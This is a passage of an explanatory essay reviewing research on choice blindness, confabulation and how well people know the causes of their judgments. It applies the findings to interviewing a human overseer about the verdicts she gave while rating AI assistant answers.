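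Did doubting the researchers make people better at noticing, or readier to say so? Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the two. It measures a person's ability to tell a swap from an ordinary trial as

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of swaps a person reports, and F is the share of ordinary trials on which she wrongly reports one. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If she becomes more willing to report swaps but no better at detecting them, H and F both rise and her d′ stays the same.

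In the waiting-room experiment, students who had heard the laboratory praised reported 8% of swaps and wrongly reported one on 0.4% of ordinary trials. Students who had heard it disparaged reported 20% and 2.9%. These rates give a d′ of 1.2 for the first group and 1.1 for the second, so the doubtful students seem to have been no better at telling when a swap had happened, only more willing to report one. The calculation is rough because it depends on one false report in the first group and seven in the second, but Marchant and colleagues also think that doubt lowered the threshold for reporting. They aren't certain whether it made mistakes seem more likely or made complaining less awkward.

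Vogel's thesis also suggests that trust plays a part. Among people who didn't know about the swaps, those who encountered their first one later were less likely to notice it, presumably because a longer run of correct faces had given them more reason to trust the next one. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) propose that people accept a swap when their belief in the reliability of what they see outweighs their sense that something is wrong.

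People can trust other evidence over their memory even when their memory is right. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people to move a cursor to the face they preferred, after the program had covered both faces. Sometimes the program dragged the cursor to the other position but showed their preferred face there. Participants rejected that face in 59% of these trials, with great confidence, and politeness would not explain rejecting the face they had asked for. When the cursor went where they had aimed but the wrong face appeared, they accepted it 77% of the time. They seem to have judged what they had chosen largely by where the cursor had gone, and an overseer could likewise rely on a log entry to judge what they had decided.

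### Attention, preference and memory

Rewarding people for accuracy has had little effect. Grassi and colleagues told 21 of the participants in their photograph experiment that each correct answer would improve their chances in a raffle for €50 vouchers, and these people objected no more often than the other 20. But both groups already called themselves highly motivated, so the raffle could add little. Vogel instead told people to look for swaps, which cut the share they missed by more than half, to 24%. Inattention therefore probably accounts for some of the misses in ordinary experiments, though not for those that remained after this instruction.

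People seem to notice more swaps when their preferences are stronger. In *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, Somerville and McGowan (2016) studied choices between familiar brands of chocolate. According to Grassi and colleagues, the children in the study noticed about 85% of the swaps. This shows that people notice most swaps in at least some kinds of choice. It doesn't show that preference made the difference, because a familiar wrapper is also easier to recognise than a stranger's face. The wider evidence on personal relevance conflicts. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught almost all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, while Marchant and colleagues cite one with adolescents and children in which personal relevance made no difference.

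Confidence in a choice may matter more for whether people object to a swap than for whether they notice it. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, each extra point of confidence on a nine-point scale multiplied the odds of an objection by about 1.5 for photographs and 1.7 for faces. Confidence was much more weakly linked to identifying the swap later for photographs, and not linked to it for faces. One participant who let a swap pass but identified it afterwards had called the choice "a 50:50 decision". A person who likes both pictures equally has little reason to object, and she may change her mind and sincerely prefer the new one. Her reasons for liking it could then be accurate, even though they don't explain her original choice.

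Forgetting is a less likely explanation when the swap comes seconds after the choice, although unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. It becomes more likely with time. Grassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people were worse at noticing a false outcome days after choosing. Ruth gave her first verdict six months before the interview.

### Why the rates differ so much

Many laboratories have reproduced choice blindness, but the rates they report are far apart even when the choice is always between faces.

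| Experiment | How people could object | Swaps noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original card trick (2005) | Speaking up unprompted | 13% |
| Marchant and colleagues, first experiment | Button | about 20% |
| Marchant and colleagues, second experiment | Button | 14% |
| Vogel and colleagues, cursor where aimed | Button | 23% |
| Vogel, uninformed group | Button | 42% |
| Vogel, group told to look for swaps | Button | 76% |
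| Grassi and colleagues, faces | Speaking up unprompted | 60% |

An average of these figures would not describe any particular experiment. The rate doesn't depend only on whether people were offered a button or had to speak up. The number of swaps probably accounts for part of the spread. Grassi and colleagues used eight per person, and the odds of an objection rose by about half with each one. Their rate for the first swap of photographs was 24%, much closer to the older results than their overall figures.

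Small changes to the pictures also affect how often people notice a swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting both immediate and later detection. Marchant and colleagues point out that the method of questioning can have a larger effect, citing a study in which detection was 80% with a guided interview and 33% without one.

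The same gap between noticing and objecting appears when people judge AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot responses and write down why they preferred one, sometimes after swapping in the response they had rejected. In their written reasons, people explicitly objected to only 9% of the swaps, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swapping. Nine people described it in a questionnaire afterwards but had never objected. Whether people fail to notice or just fail to object matters for preventing the error, but Wu considers the difference immaterial for training AI, since a company that collects ratings receives the same wrong label in both cases.

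### How much an interviewer can read into silence

Suppose the interviewer tells Ruth the decision recorded for her in the log, and she doesn't object. How much her silence tells us depends on how often people stay silent about wrong entries compared with right ones. Marchant and colleagues' waiting-room experiment gives a rough estimate. Students who had heard the laboratory praised stayed silent after 92% of swaps and on 99.6% of ordinary trials, a likelihood ratio of 0.92. If 10% of log entries were wrong (an invented figure), Ruth's silence would lower the chance of an error only to about 9%.

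An objection would be much stronger evidence. Those students were about 20 times as likely to object after a swap as on an ordinary trial, which would raise the chance of an error from 10% to 69%. Students who had heard the laboratory disparaged were only about 7 times as likely to object after a swap, which would raise the chance from 10% to 43%. An interviewer who encourages Ruth to doubt the log can therefore expect her to report more of its mistakes, but also to disown more verdicts that she really gave. He should check each objection against the original record.

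Silence is better evidence that nothing was switched when people are asked directly. When Grassi and colleagues showed people the pairs of photographs and asked which ones had been swapped, people missed 16% of the swapped pairs and left about 97% of the others unmarked. The ratio of those two rates is 0.16, so silence would lower a 10% chance of error to about 2%. For faces the ratio was 0.62, which would lower the chance only to about 6%. A direct question helps most when the person can still remember the case.

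If Ruth notices an error but hesitates to mention it, the interviewer can tell her she may object. A general remark that logs sometimes contain mistakes may not be enough. Marchant and colleagues describe an experiment in which eyewitnesses were warned about possible errors either before or after the false outcome. Those warned beforehand did not notice it significantly more often, though they may have noticed it sooner. Vogel's participants were specifically told to look for errors, so the interviewer has better grounds for asking Ruth to confirm each entry before she explains it. If she has forgotten the March verdict altogether, permission to object won't help, and the interviewer will need to show her the painkiller answer and the guideline again.

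## Can giving an explanation change the next judgment?

Suppose the interviewer does open the log at the wrong line, and Ruth explains why she rejected a painkiller answer that she had actually accepted. If the same answer comes up the following week, she may reject it. The interview would then have changed the judgment it was meant to explain, and her new verdict would go into training like any other.

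Even if the log is correct, thinking up reasons during the interview could by itself shift her view. Psychologists have tested both possibilities by asking people to explain a judgment and then make it again minutes or weeks later.

### The same faces a second time

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) added a second round to the card trick. Forty people explained six of their choices, three of them after a swap, and then chose between all the pairs again, with no swaps. Among the pairs they had explained, they chose their original face again in 93% of the unswapped pairs and 57% of the swapped pairs. When they had missed the swap, they chose it again only 44% of the time, so in more than half of these cases they now chose the face they had first rejected.

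The 57% is the safer figure because it covers every swapped pair, noticed or not, and those pairs were chosen at random. Counting only the missed swaps could mislead, since people may miss a swap because they hardly prefer either face, and such people might have switched anyway.

Random swapping also deals with an objection to older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. Typically, people rated some pictures, chose between two they had rated similarly, and rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen picture and fall for the rejected one. But Chen and Risen, whose criticism Johansson and colleagues set out to meet, found the same pattern when people chose only after both ratings. The choice could not have influenced the earlier ratings, so it may have revealed which picture people already preferred. In the card trick, the experimenter determines which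 face a person believes she chose, so her earlier preference cannot produce the difference in ratings.

People also look at the swapped face for longer, and longer exposure to a face can make people like it more. In a second experiment, 20 people did the card trick and 20 others held one face from each pair for ten seconds, with no pretence that they had chosen it. After the card trick, people repeated 83% of their ordinary choices and 62% of the swapped ones. The other group repeated 88% of their choices after holding the chosen face and 78% after holding the rejected one. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism, because that ten-point drop could be chance. The drop could also be real, in which case exposure would account for nearly half of the drop after a swap.

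Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised a different doubt about the first of the two experiments. Its participants had also rated the faces, always starting with the one they had supposedly chosen, so they could have given that face the higher number to save effort and then stuck to that answer. The second experiment partly answers this objection, because people still switched without giving any ratings. Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by moving all the ratings to a separate task about six minutes after the choices. They also included choices that participants didn't have to explain. The table shows the difference between each person's ratings of the face they originally chose and the one they rejected, relative to how widely that person's ratings varied.

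| What happened after the choice | Gap minutes later | Gap about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Saw the chosen face again and explained it | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Saw the rejected face and explained it as the choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The false feedback narrowed the gap without reversing it, and the effect was gone by the second session. People rated the rejected face higher in 24% of the swapped pairs, compared with 15% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The second row is relevant to an interviewer with an accurate log, because people's preferences grew stronger after they explained a real choice. However, they had also seen the chosen face again, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the second look from that of the explanation.

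### Political opinions a week later

A preference between two strangers' faces may be unusually easy to change and quick to recover, because few people have a lasting reason to care which is prettier. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on attitudes to school, health care and environmental policies, with a total of 372 people. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The program then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and participants went over these and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. Half of the participants, chosen at random, only read out each statement and said how far they agreed with it, while the rest also explained why. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a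 button, and they corrected about half of the false ones.

Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. Their opinions hardly changed on statements where the program had left their answers alone. Where the program had altered an answer, including cases that participants had corrected, opinions moved about 12 points further towards the false answer than they did where it had not. A week later the difference was between 5 and 7 points. Because the program chose at random which answers to alter, these differences are good evidence that the false record caused the change.

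Most of the change in opinion came from the altered answers that people had accepted as their own. Minutes later, about 70% of these opinions were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. After a week, 41% were still on the opposite side in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered opinions. The experimenter had offered no arguments, and participants had seen their usual friends and read their usual newspapers during the week.

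Did explaining the false answer make the difference? Strandberg and colleagues think it added a good deal. Their combined estimates for accepted answers imply the following shifts:

| What the participant did with the false answer | Shift minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read it out | 20 points | 10 points |
| Read it out and explained it | 30 points | 20 points |

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only the false answers that people accepted. People were randomly assigned to explain or not, but those who had to explain corrected about 55% of the false answers, and the others about 45%. The false answers accepted after an explanation may therefore have come from different kinds of people, or concerned opinions that mattered less to them. Comparing all the altered answers keeps the random groups intact, and in that comparison explaining added only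 about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance.

Explaining seems to help some people catch the error and to move those who don't catch it further, which would account for both results. Explainers accepted about 45% of the false answers and moved 30 points on those, which contributes 13.5 points to their overall average. The others accepted about 55% and moved 20 points, which contributes 11 points. The 10-point difference among accepted answers therefore shrinks to 2.5 points overall. If both groups had accepted 50%, the difference would still have shrunk to about 5 points, because the corrected answers hardly moved. It shrinks further because explainers accepted fewer false answers.

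In the second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues also timed the explanations, which lasted from 36 seconds to more than four minutes. Longer explanations went with larger shifts towards the false answer among people who corrected it, but not among those who accepted it. The researchers had the informal impression that the people who talked for longer before correcting the answer had begun arguing for it and then backed out. These people may instead have been less sure of their opinion to begin with, which would have made them both slower to object and easier to sway. Either way, an interviewer shouldn't assume that a mistake had no effect because the person eventually corrected it.

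Explaining a genuine answer did not measurably weaken or strengthen it. If Ruth's views about her guideline resemble these political opinions, a wrong log entry is a much greater risk for her interviewer than asking her why.

### Two memory experiments that seem to disagree

An overseer needs to remember facts as well as hold opinions, and the results of two experiments appear to conflict on whether a false record changes what people remember. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. The viewers marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses", and an experimenter secretly changed three of their answers. The viewers justified the changed answers, then filled in a second questionnaire about the film. They had accepted 39% of the false answers. Where they had accepted a false answer,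 68% of their later answers moved towards the false version, while only 19% of answers to unmanipulated statements changed at all.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how likeable they found 20 faces, from 1 to 10. The researchers then showed each participant three of their ratings, altered to be three points too high or too low, and asked for written reasons. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 false ratings, or 41%. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 41% as the share they missed.) After some personality questionnaires, the researchers told participants that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the false rating in only 3% of the trials.

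Stille and colleagues' 68% is a percentage of the answers people had accepted, while Sagana and colleagues' 3% is a percentage of all manipulated trials. This difference explains part of the gap. Counting the corrected answers about the film as unmoved lowers 68% to roughly 27%, and restricting Sagana and colleagues' experiment to missed manipulations would raise 3% to less than 5%.

Scoring also explains part of the difference between the studies. A viewer who had originally denied that the kidnapper wore glasses, and later answered "don't know", counted as having moved towards the false answer. In the face study, a recalled rating counted only if it matched the false rating exactly. When Sagana and colleagues also accepted ratings one point away, the share of recalled ratings that matched the false one rose to 9.5%, but by the same standard 84.5% matched the original. The false ratings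 did have a small effect. On manipulated trials, recalled ratings were 0.53 points from the originals and shifted towards the false rating, compared with a difference of 0.27 points on the other trials.

The participants also answered different questions. The viewers had to say what had happened in the film, without being warned that their earlier answers might be wrong. The people who rated faces had to say what rating they had originally given, knowing that some of the ratings they had seen were false. They could look at each face again and make a new judgment, whereas the viewers could not rewatch the film. Finally, a change of three points on a ten-point scale is smaller than the average change to the film answers, which was more than half the length of the line.

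Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The warning probably mattered, because it gave people a reason to disregard the false record, but it may not fully explain the difference. Stille and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sagana's team in which witnesses returned after 24 hours to pick a suspect from a line-up again. Only 2 of 37 changed their choice, and neither switched to the person they had falsely appeared to choose. But in an online experiment by Cochran and colleagues, 54% of those who had missed the manipulation changed their suspect, and 57% of those changes followed the false record.

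### Reasons without a false record

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that listing reasons can shift a preference even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, they showed 43 students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of which featured cats. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Every student could then take a poster home. Of those who had written about their studies, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had listed reasons. When the researchers telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

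Wilson and colleagues suggest that people often cannot say exactly why they like something, so they mention whatever is easy to put into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet but find it easier to say that a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts the view that her reasons imply, and returns to her old taste after a few weeks. Earlier, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in *Thinking too much* that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam. Disagreeing with an expert about jam is hardly a mistake, so the later experiment measured how satisfied people were with their own choices.

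The poster experiment was small. Only nine students took a humorous poster, and eight of them had listed reasons, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. It would need repeating with many more people before anyone relied on the size of the effect.

People who know a subject well may also be less likely to change their judgment after explaining it. In another study that Wilson and colleagues describe, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not. This could help explain why genuine political opinions did not change in Strandberg's experiments. Ruth knows her guideline well, and she can't apply it without reasons she can put into words. The risk is greater for a new overseer, or for someone judging which of two poems is better. Asking for a fresh verdict before the reasons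 would at least keep the reasons from influencing it.

### Inference, argument or lost memory?

If Ruth sees "rejected" beside her name, she may conclude that she must think the answer breaks the rule. Self-perception theory holds that people often learn their own attitudes by observing what they do. The political experiments support this, because people who only read out a false answer still moved towards it. Johansson and colleagues cite further evidence from Sharot and colleagues, who asked people to choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too fast to see. Only nonsense symbols had appeared, but people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Believing they had made a choice seems to have been enough to raise the ratings. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that the card trick alone couldn't show that belief was enough, because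 everyone in it both believed in the false choice and explained it.

Ruth might also persuade herself with her own arguments. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment in which people who argued aloud for a prediction moved towards it more than people who did not. Those speakers knew they were playing a part, whereas Ruth would believe she was defending her own verdict. The larger shift among people who explained a false political answer fits this account, but the lack of any link between that shift and speaking time counts somewhat against it. People may also stick to an answer because explaining it to an experimenter commits them publicly. Public commitment does not explain the poster results well, because the students rated the posters anonymously and the experimenter threw away their written reasons.

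A third possibility is that the false record overwrites the memory of the original judgment. The face ratings are evidence against this as a general explanation. People recalled their original rating exactly in 46% of the trials, whether or not the program had altered it, and those who had missed the alteration did not do significantly worse than those who had noticed it. Some of them, however, may have judged the face afresh rather than remembered their rating. The film experiment cannot settle the matter because, as Stille and colleagues acknowledge, viewers may have carried their earlier answers over into the second questionnaire. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people remember both the original answer and the false one, and compromise between them. If people gave the two equal weight, their new answer would fall halfway between them, which is roughly where it was a few minutes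 later.

Many psychologists would instead appeal to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people relieve by changing one of them. Johansson and colleagues preferred self-perception because their early recordings showed no widening of the pupils after unnoticed swaps, and so no sign of discomfort. The wider pupils in later recordings weaken that argument, unless they reflect only mental effort. Dissonance theory has its own difficulties, since the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce one of its standard experiments failed, as Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When Replication Fails*.

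The mechanism affects how much of the change an interviewer can undo. If Ruth still remembers her original verdict, the interviewer may recover it by telling her that the log was wrong and asking what she first decided. But if she has come to believe her own arguments for rejecting the painkiller answer, correcting the log won't remove them.

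## How well do people know what caused an ordinary judgment?

Ruth's log will usually be right, and her interviewer will then be asking about a verdict she really gave. In those cases he needs to know how often people are right about the causes of their real judgments, which experiments with swapped photographs don't measure. To measure this, psychologists identify the cause of a choice independently and compare it with the person's explanation. Some change one feature of a situation for some participants and see whether their judgments differ. Others have each person make many choices and infer from the pattern what she was weighing.

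### Causes that people denied

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) began the modern dispute by arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. It describes 52 shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The position of the stockings strongly affected their choices, but none of the shoppers mentioned it. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, virtually all said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood him or he had lost his mind.

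In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known detergent or their mothers used it. About a third said the word pairs had probably had an effect, but only when the researchers asked specifically about them.

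Some of the other two thirds may have been right. If 10 students in 100 give the word without the reminder and 20 in 100 give it with the reminder, about half of those 20 would have given it anyway. A student who attributes his answer to his mother's laundry may be one of them. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many students each pair had influenced and comparing that with how many reported an influence. For some words, nobody reported an influence, while for others, more than twice as many students reported one as the pair had probably affected.

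People also named causes that made no difference. A group of 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers found the scene equally moving with or without the description, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. But their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant had one. An interviewer who is sure he knows what moved Ruth should bear this in mind before overruling her.

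They also conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the feature the researchers had varied. They accepted, too, that the experiments don't rule out people reporting a process accurately, for instance if told beforehand to attend to it.

### Observers who only guess

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who can't observe the causes of their judgments can still explain them fluently by drawing on theories about behaviour that most people in their culture share. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there, and given the usual answer. That answer may well be true, but a stranger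 could have given it by relying on the same theory.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things across readers: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged her on four qualities and said how each of the five things had affected each judgment. Observers, who saw no file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

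| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but so did observers who had never seen the file, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Good grades are commonly taken as a sign of intelligence, so the observers could guess that they mattered. Readers were wrong about what had affected their judgments of the other three qualities, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

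That standard is fair, but the experiment applies it weakly. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, so a modest true relationship could easily have produced a value of 0.14 or −0.31. The numbers are also averages. If spilled coffee made one reader warm to the applicant and put another off, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was close to zero.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller reanalysed these data and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They objected that the original researchers had used inappropriate statistical tests in several of their studies. They also called Nisbett and Wilson's position unfalsifiable, which is understandable, since it can attribute any wrong report to a lack of access and any correct one to a person happening to apply a good theory. The comparison with observers could still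 test the position, because a report more accurate than the observers' would count against it. Smith and Miller didn't claim that people always have access, and they recommended that researchers study the conditions under which people have it instead of asking whether they do.

### Remembering a thought or working out a cause

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed such conditions based on a simple model of memory. A person can hold only a few items in mind at once, perhaps four, and can report them directly while they are there. Some of them pass into long-term memory, and she may or may not retrieve them later. She can't remember anything she never attended to, so she can only infer it.

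Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head may be aware of the intermediate result 315 and able to report it, but she can't explain how she knew that 5 times 7 is 35, because the answer came to mind without any steps she could notice.

The model implies that people report best while they are still doing the task. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever passes through their minds as they work, without explaining it. Ericsson and Simon argue that this may slow people down a little but doesn't change the course of their thinking. Asking for explanations does change it, because people then have to think of things they would otherwise have ignored, as the students who listed reasons for liking posters had to. Reports made afterwards are best when the task was short and people are asked immediately.

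The wording of the question also affects what people report. A person asked "What do you remember thinking?" will search her memory, but someone who remembers nothing may still say yes to "Did you use this rule?" A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?", asked after dozens of trials, can lead her to make up a theory about herself. No one can answer the counterfactual question from memory alone, since it is about something that never happened.

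Ericsson and Simon used these distinctions to explain Nisbett and Wilson's results. The women who read the job application knew how much they liked the applicant. To say how much the spilled coffee had changed their liking, they would have had to compare themselves with readers whose copy didn't mention it, which they couldn't do by introspection. Participants in another experiment had to explain why they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average, though they couldn't have known the average from their own experience.

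An older experiment by Maier, which both sides cite, fits their account well. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, Maier walked around the room and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person had tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. The solution had come all at once to those who didn't, so they had no earlier thought to remember.

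Nisbett and Wilson make a good case, though, that even a correct report of the real hint may have been a plausible guess. Maier also twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Participants who saw it before the real hint all credited the useless one and denied that the real one had played any part.

Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people gave a reason that fitted where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. However, a reason invented a second after the choice could also fit.

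They concede that people asked afterwards about their motives were no more accurate than observers in picking out what had influenced them. They also accept that once a person has done something often enough, the result comes to mind without the steps that used to lead to it. A new overseer may check an answer against the guideline clause by clause and could describe doing so. After thousands of cases, she may recognise a forbidden answer as quickly as a familiar word, and then she has little to remember.

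### A cause behind the reason

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), took the criticism further. After reviewing several areas of research, they found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions at all. They blame much of the contrary impression on poor tests of awareness and set out four requirements for a good one:

- It should be reliable, so that politeness or a wish to please doesn't change the answer.
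- It should be relevant, asking only about information that bears on the decision.
- It should be immediate, so that people don't forget.
- It should be sensitive, giving people the same cues that they had when they decided.

Newell and Shanks think the stockings experiment fails on relevance, an objection they credit to Smith and Miller. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the last one. She chose by comparing quality, as she says, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. They compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody would say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

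On this account, the shopper was honest and may have described her own rule correctly. She is no better a source on what the researchers wanted to know, though. She would have bought a different pair if they had arranged the pairs in a different order, and she denied this. Newell and Shanks call position a distal cause, one that works by producing the thought on which the person acts. They regard forgotten distal causes as irrelevant to understanding a decision, provided the person can report the resulting thought. But the distal cause is what matters to Ruth's interviewer, who wants to know whether her packet argument came from the assistant.

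Shanks and Newell, replying to commentators in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, grant that many tests of awareness measure knowledge that people may have constructed after deciding. They add that even when people are tested at the moment they decide, it is hard to establish that the knowledge they report caused the decision.

Some commentators thought Newell and Shanks's conclusion went too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warned against concluding that decisions have no unconscious influences. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accepted the criticism of the tests but thought Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence for such influences.

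### A hundred choices between homes

Newell and Shanks also cite several experiments from the 1980s in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers did. In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which tested how well people know the weight they give to each feature of their options.

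Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described both options on the same nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing, so they couldn't just click through. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely. The researchers then worked out from the 100 choices how much each attribute had influenced them.

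In the standard model of such choices, a person gives every option a value

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

where each *a* is how the option scores on an attribute and each *w* is the weight that she puts on that attribute. She tends to choose the option with the higher value. Suppose, with invented figures and only two attributes, that she weights size at 0.8 and the kitchen at 0.2. A home scoring 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen is worth 0.58 to her. One scoring 0.7 and 0.2 is worth 0.60, so she should narrowly prefer the bigger home with the bad kitchen. Someone who weighted the two equally would choose the other. One such choice reveals little about her weights, but a hundred of them reveal a lot.

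Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people calculated in this way, though older studies had assumed that everybody does. The others took shortcuts by going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or comparing only which home was better on each attribute and ignoring by how much. The researchers therefore fitted six possible methods to each person's choices, and also asked people which shortcuts they had used.

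Three studies tested the people who made the choices ("deciders"). In two more, other people ("observers") saw all of one decider's choices and tried to work out that decider's weights and method. Only the observers received a bonus for accuracy. After exclusions, the five studies included 1,144 people (723 deciders and 421 observers).

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
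|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for paid observers | 0.63 | No observers | 0.32 |
| Deciders who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, based their judgments on a single attribute. They could score a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, so the third row is important. Without these people, the correlations fall only slightly. The correlations also stay high when the researchers drop the attributes that people said they had ignored.

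Before publishing, the researchers described the home task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80, nobody guessed higher, and senior professors guessed lowest, at 0.32. This is striking because decision scientists are the people one would consult on whether it is worth interviewing people about their reasons.

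People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, well above the one in six expected by chance, but most people still got some part of it wrong. Those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. If an interviewer initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone had used the shortcut, that person's report of using it would raise the probability to about 67%.

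Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not predict it from people's reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, or belief in their own powers of introspection. An interviewer therefore can't identify reliable witnesses by asking people how well they know themselves.

The deciders were more accurate than the observers, so the study meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, and even a harder version of it, since these observers had seen every choice the decider made. Morris and colleagues think that introspection is the plausible explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it. A decider might instead know from past experience that she hates small homes and infer that size must have mattered. They think this is unlikely to explain everything, because experience with such choices made no difference to accuracy,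 and observers who resembled their decider in age and background did no better than others.

Nisbett and Wilson had suggested asking people how much weight they give each factor before they see the cases as well as after. If people are just as accurate beforehand, they may be reporting a standing preference instead of remembering how they chose. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. For an interviewer, it makes little difference whether people are reporting a preference or a memory, as long as the report is more accurate than an observer's guess.

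### Why the result may not carry over to Ruth

The researchers made accurate reports easier to give by telling participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. Nisbett and Wilson had listed this among the conditions their own experiments left untested. Overseers working through a queue of cases seldom have such an instruction in mind.

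In every trial, the screen showed and labeled every attribute that the researchers asked about. Morris and colleagues say that influences may be harder to notice when they aren't set out in a table. Ruth's cases don't list the hour of her shift or how persuasively the assistant wrote its summary, so she may find it harder to notice whether either influenced her.

Finally, nobody tried to influence the participants without their knowledge, and the fitted models assume that each person's weights stayed the same from the first choice to the last. The study therefore measures how well people know a steady policy and doesn't test whether they notice when their policy drifts. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer to testing this. It would use subtle visual cues to change how people choose, in a way they couldn't easily predict, and see whether they can report the change.

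### Verdicts that survive the loss of their reasons

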